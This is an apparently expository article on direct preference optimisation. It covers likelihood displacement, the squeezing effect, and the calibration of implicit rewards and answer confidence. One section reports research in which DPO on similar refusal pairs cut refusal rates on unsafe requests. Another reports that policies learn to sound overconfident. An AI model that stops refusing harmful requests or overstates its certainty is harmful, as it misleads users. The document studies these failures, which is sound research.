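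The losses differed mainly in the $\beta$ they needed. The squared and truncated squared losses did best with $\beta$ around 1 and the others with $\beta$ around 10, which is consistent with the theory that the squared losses constrain the policy more strongly at a given $\beta$. Comparing all the losses at one shared $\beta$ would therefore have favored whichever losses that value happened to suit. The exponential loss was slightly ahead at its best setting, though Tang and colleagues doubt that the difference is statistically significant.

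This need not contradict the collapse that Agarwal and colleagues saw under the logistic loss, because the two experiments measured different things. Tang and colleagues compared the best checkpoints over a wide range of $\beta$, while Agarwal and colleagues followed each loss through a long run at the best of three values of $\beta$. In a second test, Tang and colleagues had a PaLM 2 model judge 2,000 summaries from each policy against those of the reference policy. The losses again performed about equally well, this time with the best results at $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1. Setting $\beta$ too large reduced performance more than changing the loss did.

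## Why can the preferred response become less likely?

The DPO loss measures how far the policy has shifted towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.10. Training at $\beta = 0.1$ then lowers the chosen response to 0.02 and the rejected one to 0.001. The implicit reward gap is now

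$$0.1\times\left(\log\frac{0.02}{0.10}-\log\frac{0.001}{0.10}\right)=0.1\times(-1.61+4.61)=0.30$$

and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.555. A policy that gives the two responses 0.1905 and 0.0095 has the same loss, because the chosen response is again 20 times as likely as the rejected one. With the first policy, other responses have gained 0.179 of probability, and the loss contains no information about which ones.

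Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. Once the gap is wide, training does almost nothing to raise the two probabilities again. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, cite six papers from 2024 in which both probabilities fell during training. They use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even though the loss has gone down.

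Sometimes the optimal policy itself assigns a lower probability to a chosen response. The probability can also fall as a side effect of gradient steps, which change the probabilities of similar responses together. Whether the fall is harmful depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

### Raw probabilities and pair accuracy

Even after preference training, a model often assigns the chosen response a lower probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher probability. Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Zephyr 7B DPO and other open models scored below 60% on held-out pairs from common preference datasets. Preference training rarely corrected the order of a pair that the reference policy had ranked wrongly.

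Pair accuracy is easier to achieve because it only requires the policy to have moved in the right direction from the reference policy. In the earlier example of a training step, the reference log-probability of the chosen response was 10 below that of the rejected one, and any narrowing of this difference was enough. Ranking accuracy requires training to close the difference completely, which at $\beta = 0.1$ takes an implicit reward gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31. If the difference is 50, closing it takes a gap of 5 and a loss below 0.007. This helps explain the paper's theorem that even mild ranking errors in the reference policy can be virtually impossible for DPO to correct.

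Some of these errors should remain even if training succeeds. The KL-regularised optimum reverses the reference model's ranking of a pair only if the true reward gap exceeds $\beta$ times the difference in reference log-probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a difference of 50, that happens only if annotators prefer the chosen response more than 99.3% of the time. A long, careful answer can therefore stay less likely than a short, poor one. But the KL penalty doesn't explain all the errors, because the models' ranking accuracy was also far below what the paper calculates for ideal conditions. The paper does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

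### When the fall is correct

In the earlier example of a request for help, "Yes, later" loses probability under the optimal policy because "Yes, now" is better. A more general argument applies when developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did for public datasets. If that fine-tuning succeeds, the chosen responses look like samples from the reference policy, and the average change in their log-probability is

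$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) \le 0$$

Fine-tuning has already made the chosen responses as likely as possible on average, so any further change to the policy lowers that average. In the three-response example, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ lowers it by 0.33.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument of this kind that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. The argument holds only if the chosen responses match the reference policy's distribution, so "inevitably" is too strong. The argument's prediction agrees with Ren and Sutherland's finding, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), that the likelihood falls more when the model has had more fine-tuning before DPO.

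### How a training step spreads to similar responses

Ren and Sutherland ask how one training step on one response changes the probability of another. To first order, the effect depends on the model's current probabilities, how strongly the loss pushes the trained response up or down, and how similar the gradients of the two responses are. They illustrate gradient similarity with handwritten digits. Training a network on images of 4 and 9 makes it give some extra probability to 9 when shown a 4, because the two digits look alike.

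DPO pushes one response up and a similar one down in the same step. Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with respect to the weights, and $d_w$ and $d_l$ for the strength with which the loss pushes each. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, show that under very small steps on this pair, the chosen response's log-probability changes at the rate

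$$d_w\|s_w\|^2 - d_l\langle s_w, s_l\rangle$$

The first term directly makes the preferred response more likely. The second is the side effect of making the rejected response less likely, and it lowers the preferred response's probability most when the two gradients are large and point in similar directions. The corresponding rate for the rejected response is $d_w\langle s_w,s_l\rangle - d_l\|s_l\|^2$.

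In DPO the two strengths are equal. Suppose both are 1, the gradients have lengths 1 and 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The chosen response's rate of change is $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$ and the rejected one's is $1.6 - 4 = -2.4$, so both become less likely while the gap between them widens. If the gradients had equal length, the chosen response would become more likely at any cosine below 1. On a single pair, DPO makes the chosen response less likely only when the rejected one has the longer gradient.

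Razin and colleagues produced such falls using prompts with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
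|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |

The fall in the last row is the steepest but does no harm, because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. In the other three rows, some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. Earlier work attributed such falls to long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the initial fine-tuning. None of these is necessary, since the falls occurred when training on a single example with one-token responses, and in models without the initial fine-tuning.

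The preferred response can become less likely because of how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by the inner product of this vector and the token's own vector. The quickest way to raise "No" relative to "Never" is to move the hidden embedding along the difference of their token vectors. Suppose "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0), with the first coordinate representing negation. The difference is (−1, −1), and adding it to the hidden embedding changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −3 and +1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would then become 0.29, 0.01 and 0.70. Because "Never" is the stronger negation, moving away from it also moves the model away from "No" and towards "Yes".

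For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score compares the drag with the direct push, as the formula for the chosen response's rate does, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. It tends to be high when the rejected response is longer, because the hidden embeddings of current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score.

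To test the measure, the team trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each set with higher CHES scores than the last. The chosen responses' log-probability rose when models were trained on the lowest-scoring sets. With the other sets, it fell more as the scores increased. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of the two responses' last hidden embeddings, did not predict the fall.

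### Pushing down an unlikely response

Ren and Sutherland trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the likelihood of the chosen responses, the rejected responses, rephrasings of both and several other kinds of text. None of these became more likely during DPO, which similarity alone doesn't explain.

One proposed explanation for why the preferred response can become less likely is the squeezing effect. A model converts token scores into probabilities that sum to one. A gradient step that pushes one token down lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and training pushes down the third. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The second token has lost probability even though training did not push it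 down, and the first has gained more than the third lost. If training pushed down the first token instead, the probabilities would become 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, so both other tokens would gain.

The effect is therefore strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is typical of datasets built from other models' text. To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than that of the chosen responses had risen during ordinary fine-tuning. These tokens reflect what the model already tended to produce and need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some models end up repeating phrases.

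Their remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. This makes the first stage longer. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes changing the optimiser instead. It attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss is sharply curved, and uses a training method that avoids such regions.

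### When refusals turn into compliance

Sampling pairs from the model itself should weaken the squeezing effect, since the rejected responses are then not already unlikely under the model. But it can produce pairs that are too similar. Razin and colleagues found this when they trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For each request in the SORRY-Bench safety benchmark, the model wrote two responses, and another model labelled whether each was a refusal. Refusals were preferred to other responses, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same type.

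Gemma and Llama already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO pushed the probability of one refusal up and that of a similar one down. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out requests. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drops.

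Pairs of the same type had the highest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Human-labelled pairs of refusals and non-refusals from a more varied set of models caused no drop in refusals, even without filtering.

### Tying the responses to those nobody compared

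Guo and colleagues look for the cause in the loss itself. If annotators prefer the first response with probability $p$ and $u$ is its implicit reward minus the second's, the expected logistic loss splits into

$$-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)u + \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(u)\big) + \log 2$$

The first term pushes up the response that wins more than half the time. The KL term is smallest at $u = 0$, so it pulls the ratio of the two responses' probabilities toward its value under the reference model. It doesn't contain $p$, so we can compute it even for pairs that no annotator has seen. Ordinary DPO computes it only for the compared pairs, which leaves the probabilities of both responses free to rise or fall together.

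Guo and colleagues prove that applying the KL term to all possible pairs removes this freedom, provided an optimum exists. Training then multiplies the reference probabilities of all unjudged responses by the same factor, with a larger factor for a preferred response and a smaller one for a dispreferred response. The opening example would violate this, because the preferred response's probability was multiplied by 0.2 and the unjudged responses' probabilities by 1.22.

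No one can enumerate all responses, so PRO treats the unjudged ones as a single response whose probability is one minus the total probability of the judged ones. This adds almost no computation. For long texts, the combined response has a probability close to one under both policies, so in practice the KL term keeps each judged response's log-ratio from drifting far from zero. The drawback is that the version for pairwise data assumes a tie in every pair that includes an unjudged response, which amounts to DPO with invented labels for those pairs.

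With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ produced increasingly long replies and its win rate fell, while PRO's reply length and win rate stayed steady. On Mistral 7B, with the best $\beta$ for each method, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 20.2% for PRO and 18.4% for DPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO scored 19.2, but the two were within a point of each other on three other benchmarks.

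### The disentanglement band

Chen and colleagues ask how strongly a loss must push each response so that the chosen one doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise. Let $r = d_w/d_l$ be the ratio of the two strengths and $\rho$ the cosine between the gradients, assumed positive. Setting the two rates to zero gives the limits of what they call the disentanglement band:

$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

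Both responses become less likely when $r$ is below the band and more likely when it is above. With gradient lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO has $r = 1$, so in this example both responses become less likely. The band narrows as the gradients' directions become more similar, and at a cosine of 1 it is a single point.

Their remedy, which they call reward calibration, rescales the two gradients so that $r$ is at the midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale, which is 2 here. The name is unrelated to calibrated probabilities. In the example, the remedy multiplies the chosen response's gradient by 1.41 and the rejected one's by 0.71. The chosen response then rises at a rate of 0.28 and the rejected one falls at 0.57, so the gap between them widens at less than half its former speed.

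Estimating the gradient lengths from the output layer alone limits the extra training time. Training Mistral 7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11, and fully training a 410-million-parameter model took 59 minutes instead of 50. But the rescaled step no longer follows the gradient of the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues smooth the scaling factors over many steps, so roughly the same factors apply to every pair. When labels conflict, these factors keep raising the probability of both responses even when the classifier's probabilities already match the annotators'.

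Rescaling usually moved training into the band, but the benchmark gains were uneven. For Mistral 7B with DPO, the average over six benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 36.4. That gain is weak evidence, because three of the unscaled run's scores are identical to those of a failed run with another loss. Excluding that failed run, rescaling changed the average for the other losses on the same model by between −0.05 and +0.39 points. For Qwen2.5 7B with DPO, the gain was 0.5 points, while individual benchmarks had standard errors of up to 3 points. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model improved more clearly, winning 70.6% of comparisons in a chat test, but its learning rate was more than 100 times that of the other models, so rescaling may mainly have stabilized an unstable run.

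### Does preventing the fall improve the model?

The most direct way to stop the fall is to add a multiple of $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ to the loss, which needs no extra data or model. However, this term's push on the chosen response stays constant, while DPO's pushes shrink as the gap widens. If the added term makes $r$ equal to 2 at the start, $r$ exceeds 11 once the implicit reward gap reaches 3. Both responses can then become more likely, as Chen and colleagues often observed with CPO, a loss that contains such a term. The term also pushes up chosen responses that should lose probability at the optimum, and Guo and colleagues warn that it may work against the purpose of preference training.

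In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in the preferred response's likelihood, but filtering raised refusals more. Filtering needs only one pass of the model over the data, but it discarded 95% of the labelled pairs. That is acceptable for a narrow goal such as refusal, where the model learns little from near-duplicates, but it is a serious loss for a general dataset, where much of the information is in fine distinctions.

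For general instruction following, Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often harmless, since DPO has improved many models on such tasks. The small gains from rescaling in runs that were already stable are consistent with this. Developers have the most reason to intervene when the two responses are close variants and the alternative to both is something they want to avoid. They can't tell from the log-probability of the chosen responses whether the policy has shifted toward that alternative, so they have to sample from the trained policy and check its responses.

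## Are the predicted preference probabilities calibrated?

DPO reaches the optimal policy only if the implicit reward gaps have the right size as well as the right sign. Developers can check the size because each gap $u$ implies a probability $\sigma(u)$ that people will prefer the first response. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, people prefer the first response in 70% of the pairs where the predicted probability is 70%.

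A model can be well calibrated about people's preferences and badly calibrated about whether its own answers are correct, or the reverse. Its confidence in its answers is calibrated if, for example, answers given a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. That confidence depends only on the policy's probabilities, while the predicted preference probabilities depend on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

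### Reliability curves and calibration error

To check the preference forecasts, take held-out pairs and note which response the model favours and with what probability. Sort the pairs into bins by this confidence, and count how often people chose the favoured response in each bin. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

| Pairs in bin | Average confidence | Share where people agreed |
|---|---|---|
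| 400 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Plotting the last column against the middle one gives a reliability curve. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, and this one lies below it, so the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{agreement}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

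In the example, it is $0.4\times0.05 + 0.3\times0.12 + 0.3\times0.15 = 0.10$. Ten bins are common. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) used ten when applying the measure to explicit reward models.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out a problem with measuring calibration on the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. The chosen response wins every pair by definition, so only a model that always predicts 1 has zero error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that output uncertainty estimates, avoids this by entering every pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels.

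Calibration is a necessary but weak check on the classifier. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has zero calibration error under the two-order method but has learned nothing. Averages within a bin can also hide mistakes. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for two equally large groups of pairs whose true rates are 0.5 and 0.9. Its predictions are calibrated, but it puts the log-odds for both groups at 0.85 when they should be 0 and 2.2. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of pooling for rankings of several items.

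### How a proper loss produces overconfidence

The expected logistic loss is lowest when the model predicts the true preference probabilities, but when each pair has one label, a large network can keep lowering its training loss by pushing its predictions towards 0 or 1. Suppose that in every pair 75% of annotators would pick the same response, and that training has pushed the predictions to 0.95. If the model is equally confident on new pairs and always favours the more popular response, it will be right 75% of the time while predicting 95%. Its average loss on the new pairs will be 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 0.5. With a confidence of 0.75, the same choices would have a loss of 0.56. Held-out loss can therefore get worse while pair accuracy stays the same.

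Training sets the overall scale of the gaps to fit the training pairs. A model that orders 98% of those pairs correctly ends up with gaps suited to a classifier that is right 98% of the time, even if it orders only 70% of new pairs correctly. Label smoothing and early stopping help because they keep the gaps smaller.

Many datasets record only the majority's choice among several annotators, which can add to the problem. If each annotator prefers a response with probability 0.7, a majority of three prefers it with probability 0.78, and a majority of five with probability 0.84. Training with the logistic loss then correctly estimates how often a majority would pick the response, which is more often than a single person would.

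The model can also be underconfident if training stops early. DPO training starts with every gap at zero, so the model may soon order most pairs correctly while its gaps are still tiny.

### What a wrong scale does to the policy

If the model predicts 0.9 where the true rate is 0.75, its log-odds are 2.20 instead of 1.10, so the predicted gap is exactly twice the true gap. The invented reliability table has this pattern in all three bins.

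If every implicit reward gap is twice the true reward gap, then for any two responses

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)} = 2\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

Dividing both sides by 2 gives the condition for the optimal policy with $\beta/2$ in place of $\beta$. In general, gaps that are $c$ times too large give the optimal policy for $\beta/c$. So overconfidence weakens the KL penalty, and underconfidence strengthens it.

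In the example with "No", "Yes, later" and "Yes, now", if a developer trains with $\beta = 1$ but the gaps are doubled, the result is the policy for $\beta = 0.5$. That policy writes "Yes, now" 80% of the time instead of 53%, and the objective the developer chose falls from 1.03 to 0.85.

This translation into a different $\beta$ works only if the gap is off by the same factor for every pair. If some gaps are three times too large and others are half as large as they should be, the policy may not be optimal for the annotators' reward at any $\beta$.

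### Temperature scaling

The usual fix for overconfident classifiers is temperature scaling, which divides every gap $u$ by one positive number $T$ and predicts $\sigma(u/T)$. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest logistic loss on held-out pairs. With $T = 2$, the confidences of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the table become 0.55, 0.63 and 0.75, which match the observed shares. Pair accuracy stays the same because dividing by $T$ doesn't change the sign of any gap.

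In DPO, dividing by $T$ corrects the predicted probabilities but doesn't change the policy, because the division happens after training and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The fitted $T$ is still useful as a diagnostic. For example, a $T$ of 2 suggests that the policy behaves like one trained with half the intended $\beta$.

To repair the policy, a developer could train again with $\beta$ doubled, which works if the gaps again come out twice too large. Another possibility is to shrink the policy's log-ratios when generating text:

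$$\tilde\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

In the three-response example, $T = 2$ turns the policy with 80% "Yes, now" back into the one with 53%. For real text this means running two models at once, and applying the formula token by token only approximates the result for whole responses. (Raising the sampling temperature of a chatbot is a different operation. It flattens the policy itself, whereas the formula moves the policy back towards the reference policy.)

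Two-stage RLHF has an advantage in calibration because its developers can rescale the explicit reward model before training the policy on the corrected rewards.

### Measurements on explicit reward models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) plots the accuracy of Anthropic's reward models against the gap between two responses' scores, next to the curve for perfect calibration. Calibration was slightly worse for models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The researchers cared about calibration because they used the scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. If the scores are calibrated, a given rise in reward should mean a predictable rise in how often people prefer the model, as long as the scores stay within the range the researchers checked.

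*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* gives a reason not to pursue low calibration error for its own sake. It trained reward models on UltraFeedback with increasing label noise and tested them on RewardBench. Calibration error fell as the noise increased, probably because randomly flipping labels pulls the predictions towards 0.5, which offsets overconfidence much as label smoothing does.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* examined reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. The better calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. In a separate test on small ranking datasets, a method that trained one classifier per pair of items made well-calibrated pairwise predictions, but converting them into one score per item made calibration poor. This is expected if the preferences don't fit a score model, since adjusting the temperature can't correct the misfit.

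Data with several annotators per pair are the most informative, because they show how much people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used two such datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs with three to five). Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Most disagreements came from unclear prompts or differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, and few looked like mistakes.

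Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, using either the majority's choice or every annotator's label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it favoured, on held-out pairs:

| Dataset and training labels | Nobody opposed the majority's choice | Most annotators called it a tie |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority choice | 0.79 | 0.66 |
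| MultiPref, every label | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2, majority choice | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer2, every label | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Training on every label lowered the models' confidence, as expected from the arithmetic of majority votes. But whichever labels they were trained on, the models were about as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether predictions near 0.5 indicated disagreement, using the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

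These results show that the models often had the wrong log-odds for individual pairs. They were underconfident on pairs where people agree and overconfident on pairs where people differ, and no single temperature or $\beta$ can correct both. The models could still be calibrated overall, because a model that cannot distinguish disputed pairs from undisputed ones can still be right on average.

A reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response did better, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Its pair accuracy was about the same as that of the ordinary models. The AUROC gain is modest, and training requires several labels per pair.

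A prediction of 0.7 could mean that 30% of people disagree, or that the model was trained on too few similar pairs to give a reliable estimate. To separate the two, the models in *RewardUQ* give an interval for each reward. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, each plus or minus 0.3, the predicted preference for the first lies between 0.60 and 0.83. *RewardUQ* counts an error whenever the observed frequency falls outside such bounds. In its comparison, model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling worked better.

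### Implicit rewards

All these measurements concern explicit reward models, and literature searches turn up no comparable measurement for DPO's implicit rewards. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) plots calibration for an explicit reward model on the Reddit summaries, but compares DPO's implicit rewards with that model's only by accuracy. The implicit rewards were less accurate on held-out pairs across three model sizes and four random seeds.

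The results for explicit reward models may not apply to DPO. The same paper notes that an explicit model can widen a gap by adjusting its final layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. That could keep implicit gaps small in short training runs, though they can become very large in long ones. Agarwal and colleagues measured an average log-ratio gap of 73 at the end of their DPO run, which corresponds to a predicted preference probability of 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. Annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 agree far less often than that. A developer could check a particular model's calibration with little computation, because computing $\sigma(u)$ on held-out pairs takes only the log-probabilities that DPO already uses.

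### Cal-DPO

In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) call an implicit reward calibrated if it equals the true reward exactly, not just up to a constant. They distinguish this from the usual meaning of calibration in work on language models, which concerns confidence in correct answers. Cal-DPO does not fit predictions to observed frequencies.

Since the true rewards are unknown, they set them to 1/2 for the chosen response and −1/2 for the rejected one. With $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the ratios of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, the loss for a pair is

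$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\rho_w - \log\rho_l\big) + \Big(\log\rho_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\log\rho_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The squared terms push the chosen response's probability above its reference value and the rejected one's below, so the method mainly addresses the fall in the chosen response's likelihood. In a run on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of chosen responses dropped below zero with DPO but kept rising with Cal-DPO. The resulting 7-billion-parameter Cal-DPO model scored 34.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 21.8 for DPO and 28.1 before training. On summaries, Cal-DPO's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses was only slightly higher than DPO's (59.4% vs. 57.6%).

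Cal-DPO thus addresses the predicted preference probabilities, through the scale of the implicit rewards, but not the model's confidence in its answers. Its targets, however, are the same whether 60% or 99% of annotators agree. When a pair has one label, the targets imply an implicit reward gap of 1 and a predicted preference probability of 0.73. With many labels per pair and a true preference rate of 0.75, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ is lowest at a gap of about 0.48, although the true log-odds are 1.10. The targets can also be impossible to reach, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target for $\log\rho_w$ is 5, which would make a response 148 times as likely, but a response that starts at 10% cannot become more than 10 times as likely. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues do not report calibration error for their main experiments.

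### Confidence in the model's own answers

For a multiple-choice question, researchers usually rescale the model's probabilities for the answer letters to sum to one. The largest is the model's confidence, and ECE compares it with how often that answer is correct.

Preference training can miscalibrate this confidence even when the preference forecasts are perfect. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and its confidence is calibrated because A is correct for 70% of these questions. Annotators know the correct answer and always prefer it, but the model can't tell the questions apart. The best possible forecast is then that A beats B with probability 0.7, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. The model therefore gives A a probability of 84% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.99%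 at $\beta = 0.1$, while A is still correct only 70% of the time. This overconfidence affects two-stage RLHF as much as DPO because the KL-regularised objective favours shifting probability towards the answer more likely to be correct.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with first recording such a loss of calibration after RLHF. Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained with DPO and one with RLHF, on 2,000 questions about general knowledge, medicine and science. The models' ECE was between 0.14 and 0.20. They chose these models partly because they were poorly calibrated, so the range is weak evidence about the typical model. The official Llama 3.1 8B, which they left out, was reasonably well calibrated.

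They blame preference collapse, in which a model favours one response more strongly than people do and carries the habit over to answer letters. At small $\beta$ the optimal policy has this tendency by design, so better optimisation would not remove it. Their remedy is a further round of ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with correct answers:

| Model | ECE after preference training | With temperature scaling | After further fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
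|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62%, 64% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43%, 45% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62%, 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63%, 65% |

Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling on questions like those in the fine-tuning data. On a different set of science questions, temperature scaling did better for Vicuna and about equally well for the Tulu model. Temperature scaling also needs no new weights. The fine-tuned models kept most of what they had learned from preference training. When GPT-4 compared them directly with the original models, their win rates ranged from 46% to 62%.

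People don't see a model's token probabilities, so they often rely on how certain it says it is. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour answers that state high confidence, regardless of quality. A policy trained on such rewards learns to sound confident. They corrected this by training the reward model on additional pairs with stated confidence, and adapted the method to DPO, since a DPO policy contains its own reward. With Mistral 7B, the adapted version did about as well on chat benchmarks as the DPO model they started from.

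### Training methods compared in 2026

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used the same data to compare three methods of training Qwen3 4B for seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and trivia. For tasks with open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

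| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO lowered both the calibration error and the AUROC, so the claim in the paper's abstract that DPO made confidence less reliable holds only for the AUROC. Most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy without lowering its confidence. DPO did clear damage on the mathematics problems, where the AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how DPO affects a model that is well calibrated to begin with.

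The difference matters in practice. Xie and colleagues let a model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%, and looking up 58% of questions was enough to get 95% of the possible gain in accuracy.

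Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found a related problem in mathematical reasoning, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong and there are no preference pairs. During GRPO training, accuracy rose while the model became worse at giving correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. They show that GRPO in effect applies a linear loss to the difference in average log-probability per token between a right and a wrong answer, so it pushes to increase that difference equally strongly whether or not the right answer already has the higher average.

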